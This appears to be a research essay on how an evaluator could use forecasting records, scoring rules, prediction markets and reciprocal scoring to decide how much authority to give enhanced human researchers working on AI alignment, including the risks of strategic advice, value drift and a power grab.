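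Morris notes that a decision maker could sometimes gain by promising not to hold advice against the adviser later. An evaluator might do this by collecting some recommendations anonymously from a group of enhanced researchers. But fear for their reputation also restrains biased advisers, and anonymity would deprive the evaluator of a chance to learn which advisers are biased.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied forecasters who care only about seeming well informed. Suppose specialists expect a new method to score 50 on some test, while a researcher's private evidence points to 70. If the two sources are equally good, the researcher's honest forecast is 60. An evaluator who assumes the forecast is honest can infer that the private evidence pointed to 70. But the researcher expects the result to be about 60, which would make evidence pointing to 60 look more impressive. The researcher therefore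 forecasts 55, so that the evaluator will infer that the evidence pointed to 60.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani, 2006) explains that forecasts drift towards what everyone already believes as long as the evaluator expects honesty. When the evaluator allows for this, the forecasts lose the bias but become vaguer. In the version of the model in *Professional Advice* (2005), an adviser can effectively send no more than two messages, such as "high" and "low", however detailed their information. When several advisers speak in turn, they end up following one another, and their audience never learns the whole truth.

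Contests push forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose a hundred researchers all believe that an experiment has a 70% chance of success, and the one with the best score will lead a programme. If they all say 70%, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one researcher says 100% instead, that researcher wins whenever the experiment succeeds, which is 70% of the time. Once many researchers say 100%, it becomes worth saying 0%. Ottaviani finds that forecasts in winner-take-all contests are too far apart for this reason.

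An evaluator can reduce the first problem by collecting forecasts before anyone sees what the specialists think, and by choosing questions on which there is no strong consensus. In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people whose reputation depended on their reports told the truth more often when the answer was more uncertain beforehand (*Looking into Crystal Balls*). To reduce the second problem, the evaluator can pay forecasters according to their total score under a proper scoring rule, regardless of rank. These remedies don't stop a researcher from also caring about money and influence.

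### Choosing what gets checked

A researcher can also improve a record without making any false statements, by answering only some of the questions. Suppose someone would be right on 90% of forty questions and 60% of another sixty. They would score 72% if they answered all hundred, but 90% if they answered only the first forty. The evaluator can have other people set the questions and require an answer to every one, or can enter the specialists' forecast for any the researcher skips. The second rule still lets a researcher avoid losing to the specialists by skipping questions, though knowing when to defer to them is also a useful skill. A complete register, in which an outside body logs each forecast on the day the researcher makes it, prevents failed forecasts from being left out later.

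Under these rules, the evaluator depends on whoever writes the questions. An unenhanced question-setter may not think to ask about the part of a plan that matters most, and the researcher has no duty to point it out. A register also cannot include opinions the researcher shares only in private.

Sometimes a researcher's advice determines whether anyone will find out if it was right. When a trusted researcher calls an experiment hopeless, the laboratory drops it, and the prediction of failure is never tested. Camara models an expert with this kind of influence over how well the public learns the truth, and finds that a better reputation can make the expert less credible. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) considers a related case, in which a seller knows about hidden faults, such as a worn battery, that a buyer discovers only after buying. It finds that when buyers correct for what they don't see,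 the seller does best by being either always honest or always deceptive, and gains nothing from managing credibility over time.

An evaluator can correct for missing outcomes by running a random sample of the experiments the researcher advised against. This works for cheap experiments, but the evaluator will seldom be able to test the researcher's claim that a ten-year agenda is worthless or that an experiment is too dangerous to run.

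### Forecasts that bring themselves about

Influence can also make a prediction come true. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of producing a useful tool with its present staff, and an 80% chance if a famous researcher persuades the best people and several funders to join. The famous researcher honestly forecasts 80% and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. An equally insightful researcher with no influence honestly forecasts 30% and has an expected score of 0.21. The famous researcher's score is better (lower) because of their influence over the outcome.

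Research fields are especially open to this because people want to work where others are working. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment on a joint venture of this kind, in which each person's investment is worth more if others invest. A leader with private information about the returns often gains from investment even when the followers don't. The leader has to persuade followers that conditions are good and that the other followers will take the leader's advice. An enhanced researcher with an excellent record could easily do the second, since everybody would expect everybody else to listen.

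Having an outside judge settle the forecast prevents the researcher's own team from counting a mediocre tool as useful. It doesn't remove the researcher's influence on the outcome, because the tool really does exist. To remove that influence, the evaluator could seal the forecasts until the outcomes are known, or score only projects that received their money and staff by lottery. But nobody can act on a forecast while it is sealed. Once the evaluator starts taking the researcher's advice on what to fund, most of the researcher's forecasts about the field will concern things they have helped to bring about, so new entries in the record will be weaker evidence than the old ones.

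### Whether enhanced humans need this suspicion

On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect no major alignment problem with enhanced humans. They argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and that today's smartest people have the same basic social motives as the rest of us. The enhancement would also be modest, because enhanced researchers would need only enough intelligence to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. They would not have to keep their values intact while becoming one themselves.

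They accept that any group of people has conflicts of interest, and that these would matter far more in a group tasked with creating superintelligence. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, enhancement proceeds slowly, and the institution and its incentives are well designed. They call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

The case for enhanced humans is strongest as a comparison with AI. An enhanced human would probably be easier to understand than an AI trained from data, but that does not make the human safe. Ordinary people have often abused power, so an enhanced human's resemblance to us is only partly reassuring.

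tsvibt, who favours enhancement, names two ways in which a technology that only a few people can use might go wrong. A minority that already rejects society's morals might capture it, or the people with access might start to reject them later. tsvibt's answer is to make enhancement widely available, so that the majority also becomes better able to restrain the few. That would not protect an evaluator in the early years, when there would be only a handful of enhanced researchers. Trust itself may add to the temptation. Grant (2021) analysed a double agent working between two intelligence organisations and found that the more one of them trusts the agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against it, because only someone who trusts the agent can be betrayed.

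Values might also change without any temptation. tsvibt remarks that even values depend on understanding, and a large increase in intelligence would change what a person understands. An enhanced researcher might sincerely come to want something that the evaluator does not. The evaluator might see drift where the researcher saw moral progress, and could not follow the arguments well enough to decide who was right. tsvibt grants that very clever people can also deceive themselves, but thinks that people mostly do so about remote and abstract dangers, which would seem more concrete to someone who understood them better.

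Scored forecasts could serve as a partial test for self-deception, because people who deceive themselves are not trying to pass it. If tsvibt is right, an enhanced researcher's forecasts about their own projects should be as well calibrated as their forecasts about other people's. Consistent overconfidence about their own work would count against the hope that Yudkowsky and Soares place in people who notice when they are rationalising.

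Evidence of altruism is weaker if it dates from after a programme announces that it wants altruistic candidates, because ambitious people then have a reason to look altruistic, just as Sobel's enemy has a reason to tell the truth. Ten years of costly help to strangers before anyone had heard of the programme would be much better evidence, because nobody could have been doing it to get in. Someone enhanced as an embryo would have no such history.

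If enhancement were slow, the evaluator could compare a researcher with their earlier self. Before each step, the researcher could write down how they would divide a budget among causes, or which risks they would refuse to impose on others, and then answer the same questions a year later. Large changes would alert the evaluator to drift if the researcher answered honestly. But a researcher who knew how the changes would look could repeat the old answers, and by Morris's reasoning, even one whose values had changed harmlessly might do so.

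A record could therefore help the sceptics more easily than it could help Yudkowsky and Soares. One proven lie, or a run of errors that all favoured the researcher's own interests, would be strong evidence for suspicion. Years of accurate and apparently selfless advice would do little to dispel it, because someone waiting to seize power would give the same advice. A power grab would take only one decision, far more important than any in the record, and the researcher might never have had the chance to make one like it.

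## How much authority a record can justify

A record that cannot rule out a power grab may still be good enough for many decisions. Ignoring an enhanced researcher is also risky, because the advice may be right. The evaluator therefore needs a threshold for how likely advice must be to be right before acting on it. That threshold depends on how much harm would come from following bad advice and from ignoring good advice.

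### A threshold for acting on trust

Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *G* the gain from acting on it if it is right, and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. Both are relative to what would happen otherwise. Acting is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a side project would cost $1 million and bring a net gain of $9 million if the researcher is right about it. The threshold for funding it is a 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, chance that the researcher is right. If specialists put that chance at 5%, the researcher's endorsement needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1 to lift it over the threshold. The good present-day researcher in the first section's invented example had a ratio of 3, so an evaluator hardly needs an enhanced researcher for a decision like this.

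Suppose a researcher recommends building a superintelligence to a design that nobody else understands. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99%. Starting from a 1% chance that the plan works, the evaluator needs a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The enhanced researcher in the same example, who believed in only one failing plan in a thousand, had a ratio of 900, which left a 10% chance of disaster. To reach 99%, the researcher could believe in only about one failing plan in 11,000. By the rule of three, showing that would require the researcher to judge about 33,000 failing plans without believing in any of them. The evaluator's 99% confidence must also account for the researcher's honesty. An evaluator who is 99% sure of the researcher's judgment but only 95% sure that the researcher isn't a disloyal adviser is about 94% sure of the advice.

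*G* counts only what people gain by building an aligned superintelligence now instead of later, so the enormous good it might do doesn't necessarily make *G* large. While a halt to AI development holds, people could study the design for another ten years and still get most of the benefit.

The case for waiting is weaker if the halt is fragile. Suppose extinction scores 0, life under the halt 99 and a successful superintelligence 100. If the halt has a chance *s* of holding, and its collapse would kill everyone, then building is better than waiting when *p*, the chance that building goes well, is greater than 0.99*s*. With *s* at 50%, the threshold drops to 49.5%. A fragile halt also makes long tests riskier. Suppose the halt has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and the evaluator could raise *p* from 90% to 99% by collecting outcomes for another 33 years. The halt would last that long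 only 72% of the time, so waiting would lead to a good outcome about 71% of the time, compared with 90% for building at once. A researcher who was impatient to build would have a reason to exaggerate the risk of collapse, so the evaluator should get an estimate of that risk from someone else.

### Four grades of authority

An evaluator can give a researcher a hearing, control of a share of the funds, the power to set a field's agenda, or the final decision on an irreversible step. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and the records come from the earlier calculations.

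| Authority | Loss if the advice is wrong | Threshold | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being heard | A few weeks of specialists' time | 2% | An hour-long test, or nothing |
| Directing a share of funds | That money | 10–30% | About 116 forecasts of finished experiments, scored against specialists |
| Setting an agenda | Years of many people's work | 50% | Forecasts several years ahead, and about 50 pairs of projects funded by lottery |
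| Deciding an irreversible step | Possibly everything | 99% | About 33,000 failing plans |

A researcher can reach the first two grades soon after starting work. The third would take a decade or more, mainly because the lottery projects need time to show their value. The evaluator can lower that threshold by keeping a few rival groups going, so that the field can switch back if the chosen agenda fails. If this halves the loss and reduces the gain by a tenth, the threshold falls from 50% to 36%.

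Authority to stop something needs much less evidence than authority to start it. If an enhanced researcher warns that a superintelligence design will fail, heeding a correct warning avoids the loss of 99, and heeding a false one gives up the gain of 1, so the warning is worth heeding if it has more than a 1% chance of being correct. A record far too short to justify building could easily justify a delay, although a researcher who objected to every design would soon lose that trust. Under the heading "Proof by Intimidation", tsvibt expects enhanced people to have this kind of influence without any formal power, because developers would find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were obviously smarter and better informed said that nobody should build a superintelligence.

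### When the records would arrive

The oldest enhanced researchers might have very short records when people needed their advice. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. tsvibt (2026), in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, accepts a built-in delay of at least 15 or 20 years for embryo methods, but doubts that adult methods would be quicker to develop without a very large investment. For embryo methods, researchers can learn which genes to choose by studying the billions of people already alive. For an adult method, they would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single data point. tsvibt thinks that running enough of these experiments one after another could take decades.

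An adult method would still save the time it takes a child to grow up. Suppose, for illustration, that an embryo method is ready ten years after a halt begins and an adult method after twenty. Suppose also that a child needs 25 years to become a researcher, and that an adult needs two years to learn to use the new abilities, since tsvibt suggests that new ways of thinking might take months or years to develop.

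| Years after the halt begins | Enhanced as embryos | Enhanced as adults |
|---|---|---|
| First researchers start work | 35 | 22 |
| Results from a bank of finished experiments | 36 | 23 |
| First ten-year agendas end | 45 | 32 |
| First 25-year forecasts come due | 60 | 47 |

The If Anyone Builds It page refers to "years or decades" of work after a halt. tsvibt's earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), assumes that "some decades" are available. If that meant forty years, people enhanced as embryos would have five years of records and no finished agendas by the end. They could start making forecasts at fifteen, but those forecasts would reflect the judgment of a mind that was still growing.

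The adults would have longer records but might be less capable. The survey's target is people seven standard deviations above average, about one in a trillion, while its optimistic ceiling for gene editing in adult brains is an improvement of two or three standard deviations. An evaluator might therefore have good evidence about moderately enhanced adults just when much smarter young people with almost no record began to disagree with them.

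### Records from before enhancement, and from other people

An adult volunteer may already have a long record, but the most useful part of it, how closely the person's stated confidence matches their accuracy, may be the first to go out of date after the enhancement. An evaluator who had learned that this person was right about 80% of the time when they said 95% could no longer rely on that correction, because the enhancement might have changed the person's confidence as well as their insight. The old record is a sensible starting guess, but a few dozen new outcomes should count for more.

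Old records are more useful for testing the enhancement itself. The evaluator could draw questions at random from a bank of finished experiments and give each volunteer some before the treatment and others after it. A second group of volunteers would answer on the same dates but receive the treatment later, which would help the evaluator separate the effect of the enhancement from the effects of practice or better software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct, the evaluator would need about 290 answers before the treatment and 290 after. Ten volunteers could provide these by answering 29 questions each time, provided their errors were largely independent.

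That would measure the average effect of the treatment, but individuals could differ widely. tsvibt expects wisdom, philosophical insight and sanity to be even harder to amplify than intelligence. The hope is that if enough people are enhanced, some will have these other qualities by chance. So one member's brilliant record doesn't show that the rest of a cohort can be trusted, especially if people noticed that member because of the record.

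A pooled record is fairer to the cohort and much quicker to collect. If 39 enhanced researchers each had three outcomes a year, together they would produce in one year the 116 outcomes that would take one of them 39 years. The evaluator would have to include everyone or choose members at random. Even then, researchers with the same training would share many beliefs, so their outcomes would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, a pool of any size would provide no more information than ten independent outcomes. A good pooled score might justify giving every member a hearing and a small grant, but the evaluator could not use it to decide which of them should set the agenda.

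### Betting on slow questions

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed betting markets on scientific questions, one of several ways meant to get more from evidence that is scarce or late. A bank would sell pairs of coupons for $10, with one coupon worth $10 if a theory turned out to be true and the other worth $10 if it was false. People would trade the coupons, and the price would serve as a probability, as it did in the later markets on replications in psychology. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), Hanson's paper inspired those markets.

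Hanson's main example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously in the 1960s. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds that gave his theory a 20% chance. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or risk money to push it down, and as evidence accumulated, Wegener or his children could have sold his bets at a profit. Hanson suggested scoring people by how much their holdings had gained in value. This is attractive for an enhanced researcher because their record can improve when other people start to change their minds, before the final answer is known.

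A market could also set how much money a researcher controls. Suppose everyone divides their whole stake between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probabilities they assign, and the pot is shared in proportion to what each person bet on the correct answer. Each person's share of the money then changes exactly as the odds in their favour do. If a researcher starts with 2% of the money, and their record on the twenty questions in the earlier example favours them over everyone else by 14 to 1, they end up with 22%.

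The main weakness is questions that take decades to settle. Hanson pointed out that people buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them early, but he admitted that the extra return for being right might be small. Someone certain that a theory was true could buy coupons at 20% of their face value and hold them for fifty years, for an extra return of about 3.3% a year. At 80%, the extra return would be under 0.5% a year, so few people would bother to correct the remaining error in the price.

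Traders also need some basis for changing their minds. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that the only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to run an experiment, and few of the people betting will have done so. If traders could not follow an enhanced researcher's reasoning, the price might not move until the outcome arrived. Or they might copy whatever the researcher bought, so that the researcher's reputation would raise the researcher's score. And a market cannot fairly price the most important question, whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody could collect on that bet. Hanson thought that few people would bet even on a nuclear war destroying most of civilisation, although many would like to insure against it.

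### Predicting another panel's answer

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by scoring forecasters against another group's forecasts. In Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), *Reciprocal Scoring*, two separate groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and each person's score depends on how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to try to be accurate, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer. Forecasters can therefore be scored on questions that nobody will ever settle, such as what would have happened under a different policy.

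Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they win a prize only by agreeing, none of them gains by abandoning a lazy answer alone. Lazy answers no longer win once everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the serious work.

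In their first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as an oil price and the temperature in Sydney, a few weeks ahead. People scored on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who expected no scoring. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes. The questions were short-term and had plenty of public data, so the study mostly showed that reciprocal scoring motivates people to make an effort.

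The second study was closer to an evaluator's problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many lives various policies would save from Covid-19 in the United States. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their median forecast of total deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they typically saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September of that year, deaths had already reached about 317,000. The high correlation showed that the teams thought alike, but no one could have told from it that the death forecasts were badly wrong.

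Like proxy scores, the method penalises people for using anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of fifty people on the other side has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. With three enhanced researchers instead, the chance is 73%. Of 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the Covid study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

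Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction. They concede that the gains might be modest and limited to a horizon of one to five years, but argue that even this would be very valuable. An evaluator can probably best use the method to get careful answers from a panel that already has a good record on settled questions, but a high reciprocal score should not count as part of that record.

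### Enhanced researchers checking each other

Enhanced researchers could be better judges of one another than any panel of ordinary people. The evaluator could have several of them work separately and submit sealed probabilities for the same questions, along with predictions of each other's answers. Once the outcomes were known, the evaluator could see who was better from the questions on which they disagreed. The predictions of each other's answers would help sooner, because a researcher who can accurately predict a rival's answer and still rejects it has at least understood the rival's view.

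If two researchers' mistakes were independent, their agreement would be extremely strong evidence. Suppose each recognises every working plan and mistakenly believes in one in a thousand failing plans. If a plan starts with a 1% chance of working, one researcher's belief would raise that to 91% and the second's would raise it to 99.99%, so two researchers could together meet the threshold that one could not.

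But similar researchers may make the same mistakes. If a quarter of each researcher's errors come from a shared blind spot, one failing plan in 4,000 will convince all of them. However many researchers agree on a plan, its chance of success then cannot exceed 97.6%. To allow a 99% chance, no more than about a tenth of their errors can be shared. The evaluator could not check this directly, because showing that shared errors were that rare would take about 30,000 failing plans.

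Some sources of shared error are easy to find. The researchers might carry the same gene variants, learn from the same teachers, read one another's papers or rely on the same AI system. An evaluator could recruit people from different countries, enhance them by different methods and keep them apart for years, though their work would suffer somewhat. This would reduce the shared errors, but nobody could say by how much. Some blind spots may be common to all human minds, and a programme that began with human brains might keep all of them.

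Disagreement doesn't have this problem. If two enhanced researchers with excellent records disagree about whether a plan will work, at least one of them is wrong, so the evaluator has a good reason to wait. Mutual prediction is therefore better for stopping an irreversible step than for approving one.

### Repeated decisions and the only attempt

The best argument for trusting a record is that funders already choose projects on weak evidence, such as peer review scores and specialists' opinions. If specialists picked the better of two ideas about half the time, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study, and an enhanced researcher did so 80% of the time, a funder who followed the researcher would get about thirty more of every hundred choices right. Each mistake would affect only one project and would be added to the record. Even a disloyal researcher would have to do useful work to keep the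 position.

Much of what supporters hope for involves decisions like these. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that even if enhanced people could not solve alignment, they might design better treaties and professional rules, or speed up medicine enough that people would see less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. An evaluator could try most of these ideas on a small scale first. Institutions are a partial exception. tsvibt counts good government as a problem that allows only one or a few attempts, because a country has one government and it changes slowly.

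The argument against ever trusting a record with the first superintelligence is that every item in it comes from a problem on which people could survive a mistake. Let *t* be the chance that the researcher's judgment carries over to the new problem. Suppose the record is so good that the researcher's plan is certain to work if that judgment carries over, and keeps its original 1% chance if it doesn't. The plan's overall chance is then *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), which reaches 99% only when *t* is itself about 99%. More successes on ordinary problems would make the evaluator surer of the researcher's judgment there, but would add very little to *t*. The objection applies even to a perfectly honest researcher who has never made a mistake.

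Supporters could answer that nobody has to rely on the researcher's word alone. They hope enhanced researchers will develop a theory of intelligence good enough to work on the first try, and other people could check many of its proofs and test its predictions on weaker systems. If those checks alone raised the plan's chances to 90%, the researcher's belief would need a likelihood ratio of only 11 to raise them to 99%. By the rule of three, a record of about 37 failing plans could support that ratio, provided they were as persuasive as this one. The required value of *t* would fall from 99% to 90%.

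Outsiders would probably struggle to reach 90%, though, because they would still have to trust the researcher about the theory's assumptions and whether it leaves anything out.
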